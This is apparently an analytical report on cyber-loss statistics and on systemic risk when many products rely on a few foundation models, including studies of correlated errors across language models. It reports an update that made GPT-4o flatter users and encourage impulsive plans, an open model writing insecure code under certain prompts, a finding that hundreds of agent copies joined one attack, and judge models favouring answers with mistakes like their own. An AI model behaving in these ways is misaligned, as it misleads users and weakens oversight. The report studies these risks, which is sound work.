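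The later result therefore deserves more weight for hacks, but it doesn't show that shared software caused the growth. Some of the growth may have come from the concentration of data in a few companies. Large web companies and social networks suffered only about five breaches a year of more than 10,000 records each, with a median of 6 million records. Those breaches account for 7.3 billion of the 10.4 billion records that Wheatley and colleagues could assign to an industry and a type of breach. A company with a billion users can lose a billion records through a flaw that exists nowhere else. Wheatley and colleagues did not adjust for the amount of data that organisations held, so their figures can't separate the effect of concentrated data from that of shared software.

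### When the measure is money

The most recent large study of costs, Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), had different results. It covers 2008 to 2024 and uses a commercial database of more than 150,000 incidents. The number of reported incidents rose from about 450 a quarter to about 3,000. That is an increase of 567%, although the study reports 650%.

| Loss per incident, in 2024 dollars | 2008 | 2024 | Change |
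|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $190,000 | $2.9 million | 15-fold |
| 90th percentile | $6.0 million | $28.5 million | 4.8-fold |
| 90th percentile divided by median | 32 | 10 | down by two-thirds |

Large losses grew, but typical losses grew proportionally more. If losses above the median followed a Pareto curve, these figures would imply that its exponent α rose from about 0.47 to 0.70, whereas α fell for hacked records.

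Costly incidents became much more common, even though the largest losses became less extreme relative to other losses. In 2008, one in ten incidents with a known loss cost more than $6 million. On the same Pareto assumption, about three in ten did in 2024, when there were also many more incidents.

The 15-fold rise in the median comes from a trend line, and another figure in the study casts doubt on it. The median for the 2024 incidents recorded so far is $950,000, only five times the starting value of $190,000. The 90th percentile also rose about fivefold, so on this figure the largest incidents would have grown about as fast as typical ones. Neither estimate shows the largest incidents growing faster.

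Losses also changed differently by type of incident. For system intrusions, in which attackers get into a network, the 90th percentile loss fell from $221 million to $7.4 million, while the median doubled to $1.3 million. For ransomware, the 90th percentile rose from $5 million to $27.6 million. The Cyentia Institute puts each incident in only one category, so some costly intrusions probably now count as ransomware. But even the 90th percentile for ransomware is far below $221 million, so reclassification can't explain the whole fall.

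Another likely reason is that smaller firms now make up a larger share of victims. At firms with more than $10 billion in annual revenue, the top 5% of losses exceed $266 million, compared with $9.1 million at firms below $100 million. As the share of incidents at large firms falls, the tail of the overall loss distribution gets shorter. As a share of the victim's revenue, the median loss rose from 0.08% to 0.65%, while the 95th percentile rose only from 102% to 117%.

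Academic studies of costs have not found that the most extreme losses were getting worse either. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) used a database of losses above $100,000 and separated the "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the study found that costs were not getting worse, perhaps because companies had become better at limiting the damage.

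*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) compared three databases, including an earlier version of the one Cyentia used. After correction for late reporting, the number of malicious incidents grew exponentially over two decades, but the distribution of losses did not change significantly. For malicious incidents, α was about 0.9 or 1.0 for losses measured in money, and 0.43 for records in the Clearinghouse's data. The paper's introduction says that α for malicious incidents fell over time, but its estimates for financial losses show a slight rise, which means the tail became slightly lighter. For accidents, the tail measured in records became heavier after 2016.

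Records and money can diverge like this because a breach's cost grows more slowly than its size. Wheatley and colleagues cite an estimate that cost rises with the number of records to the power 0.3, based on data that include very large breaches. At that rate, a breach with 10,000 times as many records costs about 16 times as much (10,000^0.3). If cost follows records to the power γ, and the tail index for records is α, then the tail index for cost is α/γ. A tail index of 0.35 for records therefore gives about 1.2 for cost. Another estimate, based on breaches of up to about 100,000 records, puts γ at 0.76, which gives a tail index of 0.46 for cost. The first estimate is more relevant to the largest breaches, but both describe averages, and individual breaches vary widely.

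The cost per record also appears low among the 100 largest incidents in Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study XTREME* (2020). Those incidents involved 10 billion records and $18 billion in reported losses, or less than $2 a record, and some of the losses came from incidents that exposed no records. IBM's figure for moderate breaches in 2018 was $148 a record.

The average loss may be finite or infinite, depending on whose losses a database contains. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analyzes complaints to the French gendarmerie, which polices mostly rural and small-town areas. The losses had a heavy tail but a finite average, which insurers need to set a premium. Individuals and small businesses have less to lose than a multinational, so this result is compatible with an α below 1 for large companies.

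### One incident or 2,700

Nearly all these databases list incidents by victim, but an incident that spreads through a shared supplier has many victims. Counted as one incident, the MOVEit thefts of 2023 affected about 90 million people and are among the largest on record. A database that lists them by firm would record more than 2,700 incidents averaging about 33,000 people each, nearly as many incidents as Cyentia counts in a quarter. The thefts would then raise the frequency of incidents but not appear among the largest.

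A database that records breaches firm by firm can therefore fail to show that the largest incidents are growing. If the same number of firms were breached every year, but a growing share of them through a common supplier, the database would show no change in frequency or size, even though the breaches came from fewer, larger incidents.

Researchers know about the problem but handle it differently. Wheatley and colleagues note that a breach at a common supplier can count as one event or as several linked ones. Eling and colleagues merged more than 150,000 rows of their largest database into 111,253 incidents, because the database listed an incident's direct damage and legal costs in separate rows. Merging removes duplicate entries for a single victim, but it doesn't necessarily combine entries for different victims of the same attack.

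The most useful evidence comes from studies of multi-party incidents, in which an incident at one organisation causes losses at others. Cyentia calls these *ripple events*. Its first study, *Ripples Across the Risk Surface* (2019), found 813 of them in a database of 92,000 events, according to *Policy Implications Of Faulty Risk Models And How To Fix Them* (Baker, 2020). The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, reports from the same research that the number of ripple events grew by 20% a year on average, that they harmed nearly 5,500 organisations downstream, and that the median one cost 13 times as much as a single-party incident.

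Growth of 20% a year is faster than the roughly 13% implied by Cyentia's count of all incidents from 2008 to 2024. But the periods differ, and the number of ripple events depends on how hard researchers look. The second edition found 897 events since 2008, of which 147 were newly discovered, according to Security Magazine. That leaves 750 already known, fewer than the original 813, so Cyentia must have removed or merged some events or changed its definition. Of the newly discovered events, 108 had occurred in the previous three years. Counts for recent years therefore tend to be too low at first, which would make the true growth faster than the first count suggested.

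The typical ripple event shows no similar sign of getting larger compared with other incidents. Its median cost was 13 times that of a single-party incident in the first edition and 10 times in the second. Project Awesome's *Ripples Across The Risk Surface*, a directory of security reports, summarises a 2025 edition with more than 1,500 incidents. It again gives a factor of 10, but for losses at the firm where the incident began. The editions may use different methods, so the drop from 13 to 10 does not prove a decline.

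Cyentia Institute's *IRIS Tsunami* (2021) examined 50 of the largest such events. According to the institute's summary, the median event cost $90 million and affected 31 other organisations, and the most widespread affected 800. Compromises of a supplier's software or hardware caused the largest losses and had the most secondary victims. More recent attacks have affected more organisations, with up to 1,500 businesses hit in the Kaseya attack of July 2021 and more than 2,700 organisations in the MOVEit attack.

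The true maximum was higher than 800, so the growth may be smaller than it looks. WannaCry infected or disrupted nearly 700 NHS organisations in England alone in 2017, and it reached at least 100 countries. A database built from lawsuits, company filings and official notices includes few of a worm's victims, since most never publish a loss. Cyentia also used the lower end when reports gave a range for the number of secondary victims. MOVEit's victims are easier to count because many had to tell the people whose data they lost, and Cl0p published its own list.

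### Reporting laws and late reports

By January 2015, 48 of the 50 American states had laws requiring organisations to disclose breaches. The sixfold rise in Cyentia's count could therefore reflect more disclosure rather than more attacks, which is a serious objection to using it as evidence that attacks increased. The study partly attributes the early growth to disclosure laws, and suggests that they explain the increasing number of very small losses from accidental disclosures.

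Eling and colleagues tested whether such laws changed the kind of incident in the database by comparing the half-years before and after each law took effect, in states with enough cases. They found no consistent change in losses, records or the size of the victims. The laws therefore did not noticeably alter the mix of incidents, but the test didn't measure how many more incidents organisations reported because of them. Better evidence of some real growth comes from the database of losses above $100,000, where malicious incidents also increased while other operational losses, such as ordinary fraud and errors, declined. Better record-keeping in general would have raised both.

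Disclosure laws are a poor explanation for the growth of very large hacks. They mainly bring to light small breaches that would otherwise have stayed private, since a theft of millions of records is hard to hide for long. Uber did conceal one for a year. The laws should therefore have increased the count of breaches above 10,000 records more than the count above a million. Wheatley and colleagues found that the count above a million grew more. Because disclosure laws would have narrowed that difference, the true difference may be larger than they measured.

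Delays in recording incidents affect recent years most, so a count made too early shows a decline that isn't real. In the database that Eling and colleagues corrected, an average of 182 days passed between an incident and the first notice of it, and another 836 days passed before it entered the database. Cyentia's numbers dropped in the last quarter of 2024, but a separate search of news and other online reports found more than 3,500 incidents in that quarter.

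Late reports reduce the count of incidents but don't necessarily change the distribution of their sizes. Wheatley and colleagues found no relationship between a breach's size and how late it was reported. Delay may affect cost data differently, because the largest claims can take years to settle, as Merck's did after NotPetya. Some of the apparent shrinking in the tail of dollar losses could therefore disappear as more is known about recent incidents.

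For cost data, missing values are a bigger problem than delay. Eling and colleagues knew the financial loss for only about 5% of the incidents in their largest database. Among the 2024 incidents that Cyentia took from news and online reports, the median loss was $28.5 million, 30 times the median for that year in its main database. Journalists mostly cover big losses, so this sample can't represent all incidents, but the difference shows how much the result depends on which losses become public.

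### The claim that survives

The claim that the largest incidents grew while incidents became no more frequent holds only for American data breaches between 2005 and 2017, with size measured in records. The number of breaches above 50,000 records stayed level in that period, while hacks above a million records multiplied. Among hacks alone, both the frequency and the share of very large thefts increased.

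The claim that the largest incidents grew faster than the rest does not hold for financial losses. Costly incidents became more common, but so did less costly ones, and no study of costs shows the largest losses consistently outgrowing the others. For incidents that spread through shared suppliers, the evidence supports the view that they became more common, but not yet that they typically became larger. Testing the claim properly for monoculture and interconnection would require a database that has one entry per cause, applies the same rules to every year, and records the total losses of all victims.

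## How one fault in a foundation model could reach many users

Most incidents in the breach and loss databases happened before many companies used AI. Today a law firm's contract checker, a shop's chatbot and a programmer's assistant may all depend on the same *foundation model*, a large AI model that many products are built on. They usually send it requests through an *API*, a connection that lets one program use another, and the model runs on its maker's servers or a cloud company's.

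### Who supplies the models

According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a market report, Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The sum of the squared shares, a measure of market concentration, is about 0.41, a little less than the 0.5 for two equal rivals. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by another investment firm, a16z, gives OpenAI about 56% of spending. That figure comes from a survey of 100 chief information officers at very large companies, who expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share 89% of the market in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Both investment firms describe a market with very few suppliers, though they disagree about who leads.

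*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles spending for American businesses. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Four groups of models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, accounted for 69.5% of the spending. Just 1% of the businesses on Ramp provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from the group. Most of that 1% are technology, finance and technical-services firms, so a fault could also reach their customers.

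Spending understates the use of models that anyone can download. Menlo puts these at 4% of spending but 19% of usage.

A fault could reach users if a provider's service stops, if the provider changes a model for everyone, if other companies build on a flawed open model, or if attackers compromise the software around a model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) divides the risks differently and includes harm from tying a model to a large platform. Its example is Grok, which produced large numbers of intimate images on X without the consent of the people shown.

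### Three outages on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at overlapping times. As in the Change Healthcare attack, customers lost a service they needed although their own computers still worked. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, for 34 minutes, and that a second period of errors followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for Claude's errors, which lasted until 9.16 a.m. Pacific time. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, and SpaceXAI confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis. Americans filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT, according to Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026), but the number of complaints doesn't measure how many people lost access or how much harm this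 did them.

The companies have not identified a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or came from a hidden shared dependency. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* lists 22 ChatGPT incidents in the year to that day, averaging about an hour each. By a rough calculation, if all three services failed that often, independently and at random times, they would all be down together about once in 2,300 years. If outages happened only during the 2,000 or so working hours in a year, it would be once in 120 years.

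Pure coincidence looks unlikely, but a link between just two of the services would make it more plausible. Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*), and SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" for the Memphis failure. Nobody has shown that this failure affected Claude, but if it did cause Claude's errors, the only coincidence left is the overlap with ChatGPT. On the same assumptions, that would happen about once in nine years, or once in two years if outages occur only during working hours.

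Many AI outages begin in ordinary software. In August 2025, a slow database disrupted logins to OpenAI's services for about an hour. In another case, a cloud provider took one copy of a database offline for routine maintenance, and OpenAI's systems overloaded the remaining copies by automatically retrying failed requests. In a third, maintenance by an infrastructure provider blocked new logins, while the models kept answering people who had already signed in. Two AI companies with different models can therefore fail together if they share a cloud provider.

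Failures can also spread from ordinary services to AI products. McNeal (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors* that the Microsoft outage of November 2026 broke Claude's connection to Microsoft 365 for most requests, and that Claude then had a separate fault.

### A model that changes overnight

A provider can replace the model behind a product without touching users' machines, so a bad version can reach everyone about as quickly as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had several hundred million weekly users. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

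CrowdStrike could have found its fault by loading the file on one test machine, but OpenAI's tests did not catch the flattery in the new GPT-4o. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users both gave good results, partly because people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers felt something was slightly wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements. A staged release protects users only if someone can recognise the fault in the early group. The harm from those four days is also hard to measure, because bad advice doesn't generate a crash report.

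Faults in the systems that run a model can make its answers worse even if the model itself stays the same. In August and September 2025, three such bugs degraded some of Claude's answers for several weeks. In the worst hour, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different machines, which made users' complaints hard to interpret.

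Status pages record such faults poorly. On 27 October 2026 OpenAI posted a notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* for three of its API services. "Degraded performance" can mean slow replies, failed requests or worse answers, and the first notice didn't specify which.

Fixing a faulty model is usually easier than the repairs CrowdStrike's customers had to make, because the provider can restore an old model on its own servers. Software on users' machines still takes longer to fix. When a version of the Codex desktop app failed in October 2026, OpenAI had a corrected version for Linux and macOS while Windows users were still waiting for one, according to status notes copied by the tracking site Pingoru.

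### Flaws in open models

Makers of open models publish the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Other companies can download them, train the model further on their own examples and sell the result. A flaw in the original can pass into their products, much as the Log4j flaw passed into software that used Log4j.

CrowdStrike researchers described a possible example in November 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a popular Chinese open model, wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of their ordinary tests, and in 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model's weights had been public for ten months, and anyone running them was exposed to the same weakness. These were laboratory tests, so they don't show whether the flaws caused actual harm. The number of copies is unknown because people can run a downloaded model without its maker knowing.

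Fixing such a flaw can take more work than patching a library. The maker has to train a new version, and every company that adapted the old one has to repeat its own training and tests. Some companies won't know they need to, because a supplier may not have told them which model its product contains.

European law could miss a flaw of this kind in a small but popular model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold could overlook smaller models embedded deep in critical infrastructure. They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, whose threshold for online platforms is 45 million monthly users in the EU.

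### The tools around the models

The software that connects products to models is open to the same attacks as any other package. Malicious releases of one such package, LiteLLM, may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations in about 40 minutes in March 2026. The attack did not depend on any weakness in a language model.

A firm that installed LiteLLM so it could switch models during one provider's outage also began to depend on software that thousands of other firms used. Such a program may hold the firm's keys to several providers, so one theft can expose all those accounts.

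### How far the comparison holds

Changing AI providers can be much easier than replacing Windows, and many firms already have a second provider. Among businesses on Ramp, 56.8% paid for some AI product in October 2026, so at least 28.6% paid both Anthropic and OpenAI (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), which is at least half of those that paid for AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can also leave at any time.

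A firm that subscribes to two AI models does not necessarily have a working backup. One department may use Claude and another ChatGPT, and a product that works well with one model needs testing before it can rely on another. The remaining providers also need spare capacity for the extra requests, which is a bigger problem when many firms switch at once. If Menlo's spending shares are a fair guide to traffic, replacing Google would raise the other providers' load by 10%, replacing OpenAI would raise it by 45%, and replacing Anthropic would more than double it. Even if only a third of Anthropic's traffic moved, the others would have to handle about 40% more than usual.

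Developers can often *pin* a model, which means requesting a particular version instead of the latest one. People who use a chat app usually have less choice. Pinning protects developers from sudden changes in the model, but pinning an open model also keeps any flaws it has. Pinning doesn't help in an outage. On 23 November 2026, errors affected all of Anthropic's current models for 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Anthropic identified the cause within eight minutes and released a fix ten minutes later.

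A model also normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same question may get a wrong answer on one run and a right one on the next, whereas CrowdStrike's file contained the same error on every machine. Asking several times and comparing the answers can therefore help a person spot an error, unless the model gets that question wrong nearly every time. The randomness does little to limit the total number of bad answers. If a fault spoils 2% of answers at random, a million requests will produce about 20,000 bad ones, with a standard deviation of only 140.

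AI faults may be worse than crashes in one respect, because they may go unnoticed. Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour. A complete one-hour outage loses a million answers. A fault that spoils 1% of answers and goes unnoticed for 30 days produces 7.2 million bad ones, and some users will have acted on them.

Review by people limits that damage, but people increasingly give work to *agents*, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Menlo reports that agents account for 80% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. However, Stevens (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that business use of AI falls sharply at weekends, as card spending does, and concluded that people still direct most of it. Both can be true, since a programmer may start an agent on a weekday morning and let it work for hours.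 The weekly pattern indicates when people start tasks but doesn't measure how carefully they check the results.

A shared fault matters more if agents also check one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents that fail on the same inputs because they use similar models. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 copies of an AI agent had joined one attack. Copies of a model can therefore act alike, although these copies could also exchange messages.

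### A forecast from the record

To estimate the chance that a fault in a foundation model will cause a costly, widespread incident in the next year, a forecaster could start from the rate of Johansmeyer's 24 catastrophes, each of which cost more than $800 million. They occurred over the 27 years from 1998 to 2024, or 0.89 a year. If incidents occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.89), or 59%.

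That figure covers incidents of every kind, so the forecaster has to estimate the share that foundation models will cause. The list contains no such incident, but only its last two years came after ChatGPT's release. Even at a rate of 1.5 AI incidents a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in two years. The list is therefore very weak evidence about that share, and the values in this table are only illustrations. The overall rates come from the quietest period, the whole list and the busiest periods.

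| Forecast | Costly incidents of all kinds per year | Share caused by foundation models | Chance of at least one AI incident in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.33 | 5% | 1.7% |
| Middle | 0.89 | 10% | 8.5% |
| High | 2 | 25% | 39% |

Companies are growing more dependent on AI, which is a reason to choose a higher share. Menlo estimates that their spending on it rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. But most outages are short, which is a reason to choose a lower share. Spending of $177 billion a year averages about $20 million an hour. If an hour's outage costs customers as much as they spend on AI in an hour, every provider would have to be down for 40 hours to cause $800 million in losses. If the lost work is worth ten times as much, it would take four hours. An ordinary one-hour failure at one company would cause much smaller losses, so an incident that costly would probably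 require a much longer outage, an attack or a fault that nobody notices for weeks.

The overall rate doesn't depend much on the disputed costs of the early worms. Without mi2g's estimate, SoBig's estimated cost is far lower, but it still counts as one incident. Chance variation in a count of 24 gives a 95% range of about 0.6 to 1.3 incidents a year, although the uneven timing suggests the true uncertainty is larger.

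The size of the largest incident is far harder to predict. At 0.89 a year, about nine incidents of all kinds would occur in a decade. The next table applies the Pareto formula to them, using three values of the tail index α from the range that studies of financial losses suggest.

| Tail index α | Size that one incident in the decade can be expected to exceed | 90% range for the largest |
|---|---|---|
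| 1.2 | $5 billion | $2 billion to $59 billion |
| 1.0 | $7 billion | $2.4 billion to $140 billion |
| 0.7 | $18 billion | $4 billion to $1.3 trillion |

Even if the forecaster knew that α was exactly 1, the top of the range would be nearly 60 times the bottom. But α is also uncertain, and most estimates of it come from losses at single firms. The formula may also fail for the largest sizes, where there is hardly any data.

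Forecasting the chance that an incident exceeds a stated size is more practical. In the middle forecast, foundation models cause 0.089 costly incidents a year. A fraction 10^−α of these exceed $8 billion, ten times the threshold, which is between 6% and 20% for the values in the table. The chance of an AI incident that large in a given year is therefore between about 0.6% and 1.8%.

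## Whether models from different makers fail on the same cases

A second AI provider can keep a firm working when the first provider's servers fail, if the two don't depend on the same data centre. How well it protects the firm from wrong answers depends on how often the two providers' models are wrong on the same cases. Programs written by different language models tend to fail on the same inputs, and there is now similar evidence from models' exam answers, trading decisions and forecasts.

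Researchers call this worry *algorithmic monoculture*. The term first meant many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and now usually also covers closely related algorithms.

### Two firms and one ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if it never breaks down. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

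Suppose the algorithm ranks A first and C second, while one firm's own list ranks B first. If that firm uses its own list and the other uses the algorithm, the two firms hire A and B. If both use the algorithm, they hire A and C, and nobody hires B.

Whether this makes the firms worse off depends on how accurate the rankings are. In one version of the model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order. A larger φ means a more accurate ranking. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. The firms' own rankings are independent and have φ = 2, so each puts the best candidate first 57% of the time. The algorithm's ranking has φ = 2.19 and puts the best candidate first 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

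| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 124.1 | 122.8 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.9 | 123.7 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get 123.7, less than the 124.1 they would have got by keeping their own rankings. The algorithm is more accurate, but when both firms use it, the second firm no longer independently assesses the candidates the first one passed over. The best candidate goes unhired 12.6% of the time instead of 11.6%.

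The loss is small, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm is less accurate than that, the firms wouldn't both adopt it, and if it is more accurate, they are better off sharing it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's own calculations, the loss is about 0.2% in a case with three firms and about 4% in another. They can construct much worse cases, in which the people hired cost more than they produce, but also cases in which sharing makes no difference or helps.

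*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. The theory shows that sharing a better algorithm can make everyone worse off, but it gives little reason to expect a large loss in ordinary hiring.

### People whom every system fails

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) asked whether systems with shared components tend to fail the same people, which an average failure rate can hide. Their measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. With three systems that each fail 10% of people, that expected share is 0.1%. If all three actually fail the same 1%, the measure is 10. Knight and Leveson made the same kind of comparison for their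 27 programs.

Dividing by the expected rate corrects for accuracy, so the measure doesn't rise just because the systems are poor. But its maximum still depends on accuracy, so comparisons between good and bad systems need care. The maximum is 2 for two systems that each fail half of all people, and 100 for two that each fail 1%.

The team first tested shared training data, using records of 1,000 German loans and a survey of 3.6 million Americans. They trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether a person had a job or health insurance. They then compared models that all learned from the same people's records with models that each learned from a separate sample of the same size. Sharing the records generally made the models fail the same people more often, though not in every test. Error rates stayed almost the same, so checking each model's accuracy alone would not have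 revealed the difference.

Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on whether models failed on the same cases. Bommasani and colleagues adapted CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The adapted models had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch on the photographs alone. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the adapted models from picking up quirks of the small photo collection. In both the image and text experiments, failures overlapped most when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple final step. All these failures were errors on research datasets, so the experiments can't show how often real employers or lenders reject the same person.

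### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. If a firm asked two models and acted only when they agreed, 60% of their joint errors would get past the check at the first leaderboard's average. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the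 companies had announced no connection between them.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models. Which effect was larger depended on the leaderboard. On the smaller one, models from the same company agreed 2 percentage points more often, while two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 14 points more often than an average pair. On the larger one, the increases were about 7 points for a shared company and 5 points for higher accuracy.

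This measure only partly corrects for accuracy. It leaves out questions that both models answer correctly, which would otherwise make good models look alike. But the few questions that good models get wrong may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the official answer. The measure also doesn't count how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters just as much to a firm choosing a second provider.

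Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure with a fuller correction. It is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often two models agree, taking account of the probability each gives to every answer, and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. With four possible answers, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or 81%, of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.46. Two models that are right only half the time would agree on 33% by chance, so the same 90% gives a κ of 0.85.

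The team applied this to 130 models and compared each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models had a higher κ, so their mistakes overlapped more even after the correction. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests were again multiple-choice, so the size of the effect may differ for current models that write long answers or carry out tasks.

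Similar errors also weaken the common safeguard of using one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. A large model from Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a more capable Llama model made by Meta. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, even after the team adjusted for accuracy.

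*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting among 15 models on a benchmark of Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to shared errors, but weaker models can also outvote the best one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so if 15 law firms had each used a different model, all of them would have gotten a wrong answer on only 1.6% of questions. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, variety can limit how many users one hard case affects even when voting helps a single user very little.

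### Trades and forecasts

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, had seven language models each trade in 64 market situations. For each model, they calculated how strongly its trades responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and removed that response from its trades. They then measured the correlation between the remaining behaviour of the two models in each of the 21 pairs.

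Pairs of more capable models were more alike, whether the team measured capability by a general knowledge test or by users' ratings of chatbots. Capability and shared maker together explained 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs with the first measure and 48% with the second. A shared maker had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.28 and 0.39).

The evidence is too thin to support Ross and colleagues' conclusion that using more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated behaviour. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs with the same maker. A real effect could easily go undetected in so small a sample. Two models may also behave alike without either being wrong, because both may be responding sensibly to a recent price trend.

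The study does give a useful formula for how far numbers can help. If N models each have a variance of σ² in this remaining behaviour and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. The study found σ² = 0.021 and ρσ² = 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48. Averaging such models therefore reduces the variance by at most about half, however many are used, which is the same reduction as averaging two independent models.

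The team also ran simulated markets in which one language model at a time traded alongside random traders. The more trades the model made, the closer prices stayed to the true value. But when every copy of the model read false commentary claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than its stated value, prices ended up five to seven times further from the true value than with random traders alone. The team didn't test whether mixing models from different companies would have reduced this error.

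In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the events whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

That figure greatly overstates what the models have in common, because it doesn't correct for accuracy. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for both models. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters independently choose random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.2²), or 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on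 average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had copied the models. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, people's forecasts moved towards the models', but no more than their movement towards the true outcome would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out some copying.

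### A fixed number of jobs

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have received none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not every exclusion was a mistake.

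In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that what matters is who gets a job. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten are left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. An applicant the first firm narrowly rejects can be the next firm's first choice, because the person ranked ahead has already taken a job. The simulation by Kim and colleagues supports part of this reply. When each applicant could take only one job, those who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

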